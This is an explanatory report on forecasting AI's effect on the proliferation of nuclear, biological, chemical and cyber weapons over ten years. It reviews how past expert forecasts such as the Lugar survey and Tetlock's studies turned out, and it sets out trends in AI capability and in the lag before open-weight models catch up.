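# Forecasting how AI will change the spread of dangerous weapons over ten years

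## What is being forecast, and why ten years is hard

Forecasts about AI and dangerous weapons estimate whether AI will make nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons easier to obtain, for whom, and how soon. Governments use them to decide what to spend on inspections, export controls, disease surveillance and computer security, and AI developers use them to decide which safeguards a new model needs. The forecasts usually cover five to ten years, roughly how long a large public programme takes to show results. That is also long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced.

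Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the ability to make it, to states or groups that did not have it. With AI, capable models can spread too. Developers keep most of the strongest models closed, which means they run the models on their own computers and can refuse requests or cut off users. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, and its developer cannot recall it. The frontier lag is the time between the best closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, describes AI capabilities as already spreading through commercial, academic and open-source channels, so that analysts can no longer assume the only adversaries are a handful of states.

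AI models and weapons can spread independently. A model with dangerous knowledge could be on a million laptops without any increase in the number of working weapons, because the owners lack materials, skill or any wish to do harm. A state could also improve its arsenal by training a private model on classified data, without any change in what the public can download. The number of downloads therefore doesn't show how many weapons programmes exist. Uplift links the two. It is the improvement in a person's performance that access to AI causes, compared with the same person using other resources such as the internet.

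### Stages and barriers

A proliferation barrier is anything that keeps an actor from getting a weapon: the need for materials, equipment, knowledge or hands-on skill, the cost, the risk of detection, or a lack of intent. Barriers occur at different points between idea and attack. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, divides this process into five stages.

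| Stage | What the actor does | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Works out a design or process, in theory and at pilot scale | Missing knowledge, classified or poor data, experiments that fail where the simulation worked |
| Acquisition | Obtains source materials, equipment and facilities | Controls on materials and exports, cost, the risk that a supplier or an intelligence agency notices |
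| Production | Scales up from pilot batches | Specialised plant, hands-on skill, accidents |
| Weaponisation | Turns the material into a usable weapon | Keeping the material stable and effective, assembly, testing |
| Delivery | Gets the weapon to its target | A reliable delivery system, weather and other conditions outside the attacker's control |

Most of the table involves tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. An example is a technician's sense that a process is about to go wrong.

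An actor has to get through every stage, which limits what help at any one stage can achieve. If an actor has a 90% chance of success at each of four stages and a 2% chance at the remaining one, and the stages are independent, the overall chance is about 1.3%. Perfect help with the four easy stages would raise it only to 2%. A forecaster therefore has to know which barrier would still stop the actor if the others were removed.

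The main barrier differs by weapon. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (weapons-usable uranium or plutonium). A biological weapon needs skill with living organisms that behave unpredictably. A chemical weapon needs large amounts of precursor chemicals and people who can handle toxic products safely. A cyber weapon needs the expertise and time to find a weakness and get past the defenders, but no special material. Bajema and Zarka leave cyber out of their study, and their stages fit it loosely because production is hardly a separate step for something that anyone can copy for free.

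The main barrier to building a nuclear weapon is making the fissile material, which is also easier to detect than final assembly. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that assembly can take place in small laboratories that are hard for outsiders to see, whereas making fissile material needs large infrastructure or gives off detectable emissions. Inspectors have long concentrated on the material for that reason. AI can strengthen this kind of barrier as well as weaken it. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect that AI will likely improve detection and crisis response, but also give states and other actors more sophisticated weapons. A forecast that counts only the ways AI helps attackers will therefore overestimate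 how far weapons spread.

### Actors and intent

The actors are states, organised groups and lone individuals. States have laboratories, money and territory where they can hide things, and the richer ones can build AI systems around their own classified data. Groups and individuals mostly depend on public models and commercial tools. These categories overlap, especially in cyber operations, where states work through contractors, volunteers and criminal proxies.

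Ability alone does not make any of these actors dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists uses a common shorthand from security analysis, threat = intent × capability, in which the threat is zero if either term is zero. A university microbiologist may have many of the relevant skills but no wish to hurt anyone. Bajema and Zarka note that information useful for biological attacks has become steadily more accessible over three decades, yet few non-state actors have gone from interest to action. People who do want to cause harm also compare these weapons with conventional ones, which are easier to get and control.

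That is a good reason not to assume that attacks will rise as much as capability, but it is less reassuring than it looks. If only one person in a million would ever want to use such a weapon, there would probably be no such person among a thousand specialists with the capability, but about fifty among fifty million people with it. Intent also responds to capability. Allison and Herzog argue that states that once gave up on a bomb because of its complexity may come to see it as feasible, in which case AI would increase both capability and intent.

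### Base rates, hazard rates and compounding

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. For example, three events in sixty years give a base rate of 5% a year. Forecasters use the base rate to estimate a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

To turn a yearly figure into a ten-year one, it is easiest to work out the chance that nothing happens. With a hazard rate *f*, one year passes quietly with probability 1 − *f*. If the rate stays constant, *T* years in a row pass quietly with probability (1 − *f*)^*T*. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

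P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Adding 1% ten times gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the futures in which the event happens more than once. The error grows with the rate. At 10% a year, the ten-year chance is 65%, but adding gives 100%.

The formula assumes a constant hazard rate, but forecasters disagree about whether AI will change that rate. If the rate is 1% a year for five years and then 3% for the next five, multiplying together each year's probability of no event and subtracting the result from 1 gives a ten-year risk of 18%, nearly double the risk at a constant 1%. Compounding a base rate from the years before capable AI therefore assumes that AI makes no difference.

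Rare events are also difficult to forecast because their starting rate is hard to estimate. Consider a type of attack that has never occurred in thirty years of records. If the true annual probability were 1%, the chance of seeing no attacks in that time would be 74%. If it were 5%, the chance would still be 21%. The record is reasonably consistent with both rates, yet they imply ten-year risks of 9.6% and 40%.

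### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a stated date. A conditional forecast gives that probability on the assumption that something else happens first, for example that AI reaches a stated test score. A scenario describes one coherent way the future could unfold, without assigning it a probability.

Climate scientists make a similar distinction between predictions and projections. The California Public Utilities Commission's reference sheet of climate adaptation terms defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, and a projection as the simulated response to an assumed path of emissions. Someone who publishes a projection is not claiming that emissions will follow that path.

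In forecasts about weapons, it is easy to mistake a conditional probability for an overall one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the chance of an AI-assisted attack at 5% if models pass a certain test and 1% if they don't, and the chance that they pass at 60%. The overall forecast is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1%, or 3.4%. A headline with only the 5% figure would omit the condition that models pass the test.

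The numbers in these forecasts come largely from superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, and from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting specialists' judgements where data are scarce.

Planners can also use scenarios, which describe several possible futures instead of predicting one. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) credits Peter Schwartz and colleagues at the oil company Shell with showing, in the early 1980s, that several contrasting scenarios could teach planners more than a single prediction. Planners can attach signposts to each scenario, which are observable events chosen in advance to show which future is arriving and to trigger a review or an action. But a story with names and dates feels likely, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Scenarios therefore cannot support predictions, though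 *The rise of the futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) describes policymakers using fictional ones to make predictions about AI and other new technologies.

### Randomness, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Even a well-posed forecast can mix two kinds of uncertainty. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates them using a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has one. The chance is at least 1/6, because one of the six faces certainly has a star, and it could be as high as 4/6, because the three hidden faces might all have stars.

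Risk analysts distinguish between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. The roll of a die is aleatory, and more rolls would reveal its pattern. Not knowing what is on the die's hidden faces is epistemic, and no theory of dice can resolve it. Lohn observes that cyber intrusions happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, though much about attackers' motives and new methods remains unknown. Catastrophic risks from AI have no run of past cases to learn from, so most of the uncertainty about them is epistemic. Allison and Herzog reach the same view of nuclear proliferation. They see the success of a particular intelligence operation as partly luck, but the larger unknown is how fast AI will improve the tools for hiding a nuclear programme and for finding one.

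Analysts use the term deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works or the probabilities to put into it. The definition used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which appears in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), adds disagreement about how to value the possible outcomes. For such conditions, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) presents robust decision making, which means choosing near-term actions that would work reasonably well across many plausible futures. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for the most advanced AI even the list of possible harmful events is incomplete, so there is nothing definite to assign probabilities to. That seems right for wholly new kinds of harm, but it is less persuasive for the weapons considered here, where the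 harmful event is usually easy to name (a state tests a bomb, a group releases an agent) and the disagreement is about how it would happen and how likely it is.

### What makes this horizon hard

Secrecy compounds the problem of rarity, because a base rate includes only the programmes that came to light. Iraq had an extensive clandestine nuclear programme that international inspectors largely missed until 1991, and states that work on biological weapons almost always hide it. Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compares security forecasting with stock-picking. Professional stock-pickers rarely beat the market for long, even though information is plentiful and regulated and the players mostly want the same thing. Security analysts have to work with partial information, some of it planted to deceive them.

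Adversaries also adapt to how closely they are monitored. While detection is strong, a state may build up civilian nuclear technology and put off the decision to make a weapon. It may then pursue one secretly if detection weakens, or race to build one if it fears exposure. A trend that held under one inspection system may therefore not hold under the next. Timing is even harder to forecast than direction. Europeans had discussed the possibility of a great war for decades before 1914, yet bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, as Danzig recounts from the historian Niall Ferguson's work.

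AI develops faster than researchers can study it. By the time they recruit participants, run an experiment and publish, the model they tested may be out of date. The Federation of American Scientists adopts the term "evidence dilemma" for the resulting choice governments face between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until a capability has already spread. Ten years is a long time at this pace. Danzig wrote in 2011, well before today's language models, that experts already considered it generally unpredictable how software would evolve over five to ten years.

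Forecasts can also change what they predict. The team that prepared the IPCC's emissions scenarios around 2000 resisted pressure to attach probabilities to them, partly because societies react to what they learn about their own future. Weapons forecasts have the same problem, which also makes them harder to score. Suppose a warning in 2027 leads governments to make DNA-synthesis companies screen their orders, and no attack follows by 2037. The outcome alone would not show whether the warning was mistaken or had prevented an attack.

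## How earlier ten-year forecasts of weapons proliferation turned out

Some older forecasts about dangerous weapons can now be compared with what happened. The most famous dates from March 1963, when a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that if efforts to reach a treaty failed, the number of nuclear powers could grow from four to 10 by 1970, and to 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons.

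Far fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons than Kennedy had warned. By the end of 1975, China and India had joined the original four nuclear powers in testing a device, and Israel had probably built weapons without announcing them. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues count nine nuclear-armed states in 2023. They give Kennedy's figure as "25 or more", which overstates what he said. Kennedy gave 25 as the top of a range and called it a possibility, and his figures for specific years assumed that efforts such as the test-ban talks would fail. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban in August 1963, and most other governments later joined the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Nobody can say how many nuclear powers there would have been without those agreements.

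### The Lugar survey

Kennedy also gave no probabilities, which makes his warning hard to score. Four decades later, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) did give probabilities. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in proliferation and national security in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. They included former defence secretaries, arms inspectors, generals and academics. Lugar recruited from both the political left and right and wrote to several dozen people abroad, but left out serving US administration officials.

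He asked for the probability of four kinds of attack within five years and within ten. The nuclear question covered an attack with a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world, by anyone. The biological and chemical questions covered only major terrorist attacks with "numerous fatalities". The radiological question covered terrorists affecting a major part of a city with a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material.

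| Type of attack | 5 years: average | 5 years: median | 10 years: average | 10 years: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Biological | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

Most of the averages are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. For example, four of the 79 people who answered the ten-year nuclear question put the chance at 100%, and only one put it at zero.

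Lugar also asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Respondents agreed fairly closely about the first decade, with 60 of 77 expecting two to five new nuclear states. Their twenty-year answers ranged from 0 to 50.

### Scoring the answers

Booker, Baxter and Scouras re-analysed the survey nearly twenty years later in a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study, *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024). They found that none of the attacks had happened.

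For chemical weapons, that result depends on the wording. The Syrian government used chemical weapons repeatedly during the country's civil war, and a nerve-agent attack near Damascus in August 2013 killed hundreds of people. The attack fell within the ten-year window and caused enough deaths to qualify, but a state carried it out, and Lugar had asked about terrorists. If his chemical question had covered any attacker, as his nuclear question did, the attack would have counted and the experts' 30.5% would look too low.

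North Korea poses a similar problem for the count of new nuclear states. Lugar asked about countries that did not "currently possess a working nuclear weapon". In February 2005, while the survey was under way, North Korea announced that it had nuclear weapons. It first tested one in October 2006. No other country had joined by mid-2025, when the twenty-year window closed, so the total is one if North Korea is counted from its test and zero if its announcement is believed.

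How badly do these outcomes reflect on the experts? For the attacks, suppose that the four ten-year averages were exactly right and that the risks were independent of one another. The chance that none of the attacks would happen is then the product of the four chances of escaping each one:

0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602 ≈ 0.20

If the experts were right and the risks were independent, a decade with none of the four kinds of attack would still have had a one-in-five chance, so such a decade is only weak evidence against them. The risks were probably not independent, as Lugar warned. A single capable group might be behind several kinds of attack, which would make the attacks more likely to occur in the same decade and raise the chance of a decade with none. At the extreme, if the other three attacks could happen only in a decade that also had a dirty bomb attack, that chance would be 60%.

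The second decade also passed without any of the attacks. If the risks had stayed the same, the chance of twenty years without one would be about 4% assuming the attacks were independent, and 36% assuming they were as strongly correlated as possible. But the experts gave no attack probabilities for the second decade, so this tests only an extension of their forecast.

Booker and colleagues judge the experts more harshly, calling their predictions poor partly because very few people answered 0%. That is a strange test, since a 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen. Another of their calculations supports a milder judgment. They treated the spread of answers about a nuclear attack as a starting belief and updated it to account for the years without an attack that followed. The average ten-year probability fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this only as an illustration,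 but it gives a fair idea of how little a decade without an attack should change a forecast.

The forecasts of new nuclear states did worse. A Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. With an average of *m* events, the chance of seeing no more than one is e^−m × (1 + m). Taking the experts' median of six as the average for twenty years:

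e^−6 × (1 + 6) ≈ 0.017

If six had been the right number to expect, the chance of seeing one new nuclear state or none would have been only about 2%. If North Korea doesn't count, the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.2%. This is much stronger evidence that the experts overestimated the risk.

The evidence is not quite as strong as 2% suggests, because proliferation may come in cascades. One respondent predicted that if Iran got the bomb, the non-proliferation regime would almost certainly collapse and "the race will be on". As an invented example, suppose there was an even chance of a cascade, with an average of ten new nuclear states if it happened and two if it didn't. The overall average would still be six, but the chance of seeing one or none would be about 20%. Even so, only 3 of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question expected fewer than two new nuclear states.

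Other forecasts from those years are just as hard to tell apart by their results. Scouras's *Framing the Questions* collects estimates of the chance that terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb. In 2004 the former US defence secretary William Perry gave even odds within a decade. In 2005 the physicist David Albright gave less than 1% over ten years, and in 2007 the nuclear-security researcher Matthew Bunn calculated 29%. Also in 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin estimated a 10–20% chance *per year* of an attack on an American or European city, which compounds to 65–89% over a decade.

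No such attack took place, and Albright's forecast scored best. But a decade without an attack was only about twice as likely under Albright's forecast as under Perry's. A reader who found the two equally credible at the start should now favour Albright's by about two to one, even though the forecasts differed by a factor of fifty or more. Garwin's estimate did worse, because his rates implied an 11% to 35% chance of ten years without an attack.

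### What was wrong with the survey

Lugar wrote that his survey was not a scientific poll, and Booker and colleagues explain why that matters. Lugar and his staff chose people they knew and respected, so the results reflect the views of that group, not those of proliferation experts in general. The reply rate was good (85 out of 132) and the group was politically mixed, but neither corrects for this selection. Some critics suspect a bias towards alarm, because the people most worried about a threat are the most likely to make a career of studying it, and a greater threat makes their expertise more valuable.

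The survey also covered more subjects than any one person could know well. Almost everyone answered almost every question, so a specialist in uranium enrichment was probably also guessing about biological weapons. The exception was the twenty-year question, which more than a quarter of the group skipped.

Lugar did not define terms such as "nuclear explosion" or "terrorist", and did not ask the experts to explain how they reached their numbers or to give a range around each one. That makes the wide spread of answers hard to interpret. On the ten-year nuclear question, the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was about 26 percentage points, nearly as large as the average. Across all the attack questions, the type of weapon and the length of the forecast period together explained only 8% of the variation. The rest presumably came from differences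 between the experts that Lugar did not record.

About 12% of all responses fell in the 50–59% band, against roughly 4% in each of the bands on either side. Many of these people probably wrote "50%", which could mean either that they had considered the question and judged the odds to be even, or that they had no idea. If some of them meant "don't know", their answers pulled the averages up.

Booker and colleagues also noticed that the ten-year averages were too low to fit the five-year ones. If the chance of a radiological attack is 27.1% in each five-year period, the ten-year chance is 1 − 0.729², or 47%, but the experts' average was 39.8%. Some of that gap could come from averaging people who disagree, which can make a group look inconsistent even when no expert has made an error. If two experts give five-year chances of 0% and 40% and each compounds correctly, their ten-year answers are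 0% and 64%, which average 32%. Compounding their five-year average of 20% gives 36%.

Lugar put the combined risk of some attack at up to 50% over five years and up to 70% over ten, but did not show how he calculated these figures. Booker and colleagues could not derive either one from the averages or medians. Combining the four medians as if the risks were independent gives similar figures of 48% and 67%, but Lugar had told readers that this method was invalid.

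Later writers mostly repeated the numbers without his warnings. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey between 2005 and mid-2023. They class 105 of them as uncritical, which is slightly harsh because 15 of those raised doubts about the survey before using its results. Of the 94 documents that quoted specific values, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. A master's thesis on New York's readiness for a dirty bomb called the survey perhaps "the most compelling case" for the probability of such an attack. The organisers were partly responsible. A former aide to Lugar told the researchers that the report put the percentages up front because they would attract the press, although the organisers thought the written answers were more informative.

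### Ranking countries over 25 years

A smaller study had better results. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies the accuracy of political experts, collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997, which he, Karvetski and colleagues later scored in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The first round had 13 participants, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation, and the second had 34, including 11 specialists. The others were highly educated generalists, some of them experts in other fields.

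In each round, Tetlock gave the forecasters 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries. They estimated the chance that each would officially declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. By the time the last window closed in 2022, three countries had met this definition: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea, which fairly clearly counts from its 2006 test.

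The researchers' main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. At ten years the specialists averaged 0.03 and the generalists 0.06. A forecaster who knew in advance how many of the candidates would go nuclear, but not which ones, and gave each the same probability would have scored 0.09. Both groups beat that benchmark, which shows they had skill, and they still beat it at 25 years, with 0.05 and 0.08.

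In the later commentary, Tetlock and colleagues used another measure, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that went nuclear than to a randomly chosen country that didn't, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

The specialists' AUC was 0.98 for five-year forecasts and 0.97 for 25-year forecasts, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. If a government had acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast put the probability of proliferation at 30% or more, it would have acted in 82% of the cases where proliferation occurred and responded to a false alarm in 4% of the cases where it didn't.

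Specialists also raised fewer false alarms. Across all three time spans, 23% of their forecasts above 50% were for events that did not happen, compared with 45% for generalists. The specialists exaggerated the danger less than the generalists did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected proliferation experts to exaggerate it because doing so makes their field look important.

| Country | Specialists' average 25-year forecast | Generalists' average | Declared and tested? |
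|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

Generalists saw roughly the same risk in Iraq as in Pakistan. The political scientist Etel Solingen suggests that they relied on a simple theory that any threatened state with the means will eventually build a bomb. Specialists also considered what holds states back, such as domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of military attack.

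In 1997 the same people also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions, and on this subject the specialists did no better than the generalists. Accuracy also fell faster with time, with AUC dropping from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25. Another political scientist, Daniel Treisman, suggests that expertise is most useful when events follow regular causes that are not obvious to everyone. Building a nuclear weapon has known technical requirements and few countries are candidates to do it, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Long-range forecasts therefore lose accuracy at a rate that depends on the subject, and expertise does not guarantee an advantage. Averaging many people's forecasts did help in both subjects, and it helped most at 25 years.

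The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. The samples were small, the test of expertise was crude (in 1988, a single true-or-false question about the person's career) and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to put down zero, and 65% of all the answers were zeros. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. Beyond the weaknesses they acknowledge, the proliferation result rests on only three countries, so one more nuclear state in an unexpected place would have noticeably lowered the AUC of 0.97.

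Iran came close to building a weapon, so the researchers rescored the forecasts as though it had. The specialists' lead grew slightly, because they had rated Iran a little more likely to build one than the generalists had. When the researchers imagined an arms race that also spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, everyone's scores got much worse and the specialists' lead shrank but did not disappear.

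### Why a good ranking is not enough

AUC depends only on how the forecasts rank the countries. Suppose three of twenty countries acquire nuclear weapons. One forecaster gives each of those three a 90% chance and each of the other seventeen 60%. Another gives the three 9% each and the rest 6%. Both have a perfect AUC of 1, but the first expects about 13 new nuclear states and the second about one. A government could use either list to decide which countries to watch, but to decide how much to spend on watching them, it would need to know whose expected total is closer to the truth.

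Tetlock's specialists did better than his generalists mainly because they put more probability on the right countries. The specialists' average 25-year forecasts for all 23 candidates included in either round add up to about 3.8 new nuclear powers, and the generalists' add up to about 4.0. Three countries became nuclear powers, so both groups were somewhat too high, by similar amounts.

The Lugar experts were much further off than Tetlock's forecasters on the number of new nuclear states. Their median forecast was six over twenty years, and the actual number was one or none. They had followed the exposure of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, and made their forecasts at a time of great alarm about terrorism. The form of the question may also have mattered. Tetlock's forecasters had to consider each country in turn, and it is harder to reach six when one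 has to name the countries. Nobody has tested this explanation on the two groups, though, and they forecast different periods.

### Warnings that lead to prevention

Defenders of an alarming forecast that did not come true can always say that people heeded the warning, and sometimes they are right. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had nuclear weapons on their territory. By Senator Richard Lugar's account, these were enough to make them the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers in the world. All three gave up the weapons with help from a programme, founded by Lugar and Senator Sam Nunn, that paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Someone who warned in 1991 of three new nuclear states would have been describing a real danger that governments then removed.

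Whether prevention excuses a wrong forecast depends on what the forecaster was asked. Kennedy's warning applied only if prevention failed, so partial success leaves it untested. Lugar asked his respondents how likely an attack or a new nuclear state was, with no such condition. A good answer would already account for expected prevention, and the respondents knew the existing programmes well. They can blame prevention for their error only if governments did more than the respondents had reason to expect.

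Little evidence suggests that the survey itself led governments to do more. Booker and colleagues found no official US policy document that cited it, and only three federal documents of any kind. They concluded that it mostly reinforced what people already believed. Other prevention may still have worked. Many foiled plots during the decade would suggest that the danger was real and the defences good. If there were hardly any serious attempts, a simpler explanation is that few people were trying, though secrecy makes counts of attempts incomplete.

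Conditional forecasts would have made the question easier to settle. Lugar asked how much more governments should spend on non-proliferation, and the median answer was 50%, but he did not ask how much that would reduce the risk. If respondents had given one probability for current spending and another for the higher figure, a later scorer could have used the one that matched what governments did. The political scientist Paul Poast makes a related complaint about the Tetlock study. He argues that the probability that Iran will get a bomb is of limited use to policymakers, who would rather know how sanctions or the threat of an attack would change it.

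### From slow-moving politics to fast-moving AI

Tetlock and colleagues studied subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years. Nuclear proliferation fits because enrichment plants take years to build, alliances last for decades and the countries with a motive are mostly the same as a generation ago. These factors still change slowly, and the specialists' record is encouraging for forecasts that depend on them. The speed of AI progress is a separate forecasting problem with its own record, and AI could disrupt the slow pattern of proliferation.

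AI will probably help some countries build a bomb more than others. A country that has nuclear material but lacks design skills might gain a great deal, while one with skilled engineers but no material might gain very little. The specialists' ranking of candidates would then change, and experience with the old ranking could mislead them. If AI instead made a bomb easier to build for every candidate by the same proportion, the ranking would still hold and only their estimate of the overall likelihood would be wrong.

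The specialists' forecasts for longer periods came closest to compounding a constant yearly risk, which was the right approach from 1988 to 2022 because the rate of proliferation stayed fairly steady. Tetlock and colleagues point out that such forecasters are more exposed if the rate suddenly changes. They found a similar problem in their questions about nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no such weapons were used, but they would have scored worse if any had been.

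These studies provide little evidence about biological or cyber weapons, where AI may matter most. Tetlock did not ask his forecasters about them. Lugar left out cyber weapons and asked about only one rare kind of biological attack. No such attack occurred, so his results do not show whether the experts who worried most about biological attacks understood them better than the rest.

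## Trend data: how fast AI capabilities improve and spread

Tetlock's nuclear specialists could rank countries 25 years ahead because the causes of proliferation changed slowly. AI has no such steady history. Forecasters usually choose a measure of AI progress, fit a line or curve to a few years of test results, and assume that the trend will continue. Different measures give different trends, and a few years of data can't show whether any of them will last ten years.

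### Measuring capability

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the top score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The difference of 8 points is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

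A simple extrapolation could start from o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which scored about 137. A line rising 14 points a year from there reaches 167 by November 2026, which is below Fable 5.2's score. If the top score rose at that pace for ten more years, it would reach 314. At 6 points a year, it would reach 234. Nobody can say what a model with either score could do, because the index has no meaning apart from the tests that go into it.

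METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. The tasks are mostly in software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, and estimates that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Epoch AI fits a trend to the logarithm of METR's figures, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.

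A small error in the doubling time leads to a very large error in a ten-year forecast. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every 5.5 months, the horizon after ten years would be about 44 million hours, or 22,000 working years. Doubling every 11 months, it would be about 11.5 working years. Both rates might fit a short, noisy record reasonably well.

### When the trend changes

These trends have already sped up at least once. The Epoch index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. A line fitted to the index in early 2024 would have predicted about half of the progress that followed.

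*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. If so, better models could speed up the development of their successors, and a straight-line extrapolation would underestimate future progress.

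*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If so, each company sped up once, and there is no reason to expect a series of speed-ups. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph, on which the recent trend rises 29 points a year. A jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the data points quite well. METR's assessment argues against a jump alone. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

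There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about six times in 2023. If the current rate continued for ten more years, quarterly additions would be about 9,500 times as large as today's. Better chips could supply part of that increase, but the money and electricity for the rest would be hard to find. Progress would probably have to depend more on better methods and less on additional hardware long before 2036.

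Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if each doubling takes 5.5 months, AI's performance on real work would lag the benchmark estimates by a little over two years. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer. Performance on real work is still improving quickly. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% in October, up from 23% in March.

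### The frontier lag

The figures so far describe the best models, which are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how long their abilities take to spread by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reaches a score to when a developer publishes the weights of a model with the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the lag was 177 days.

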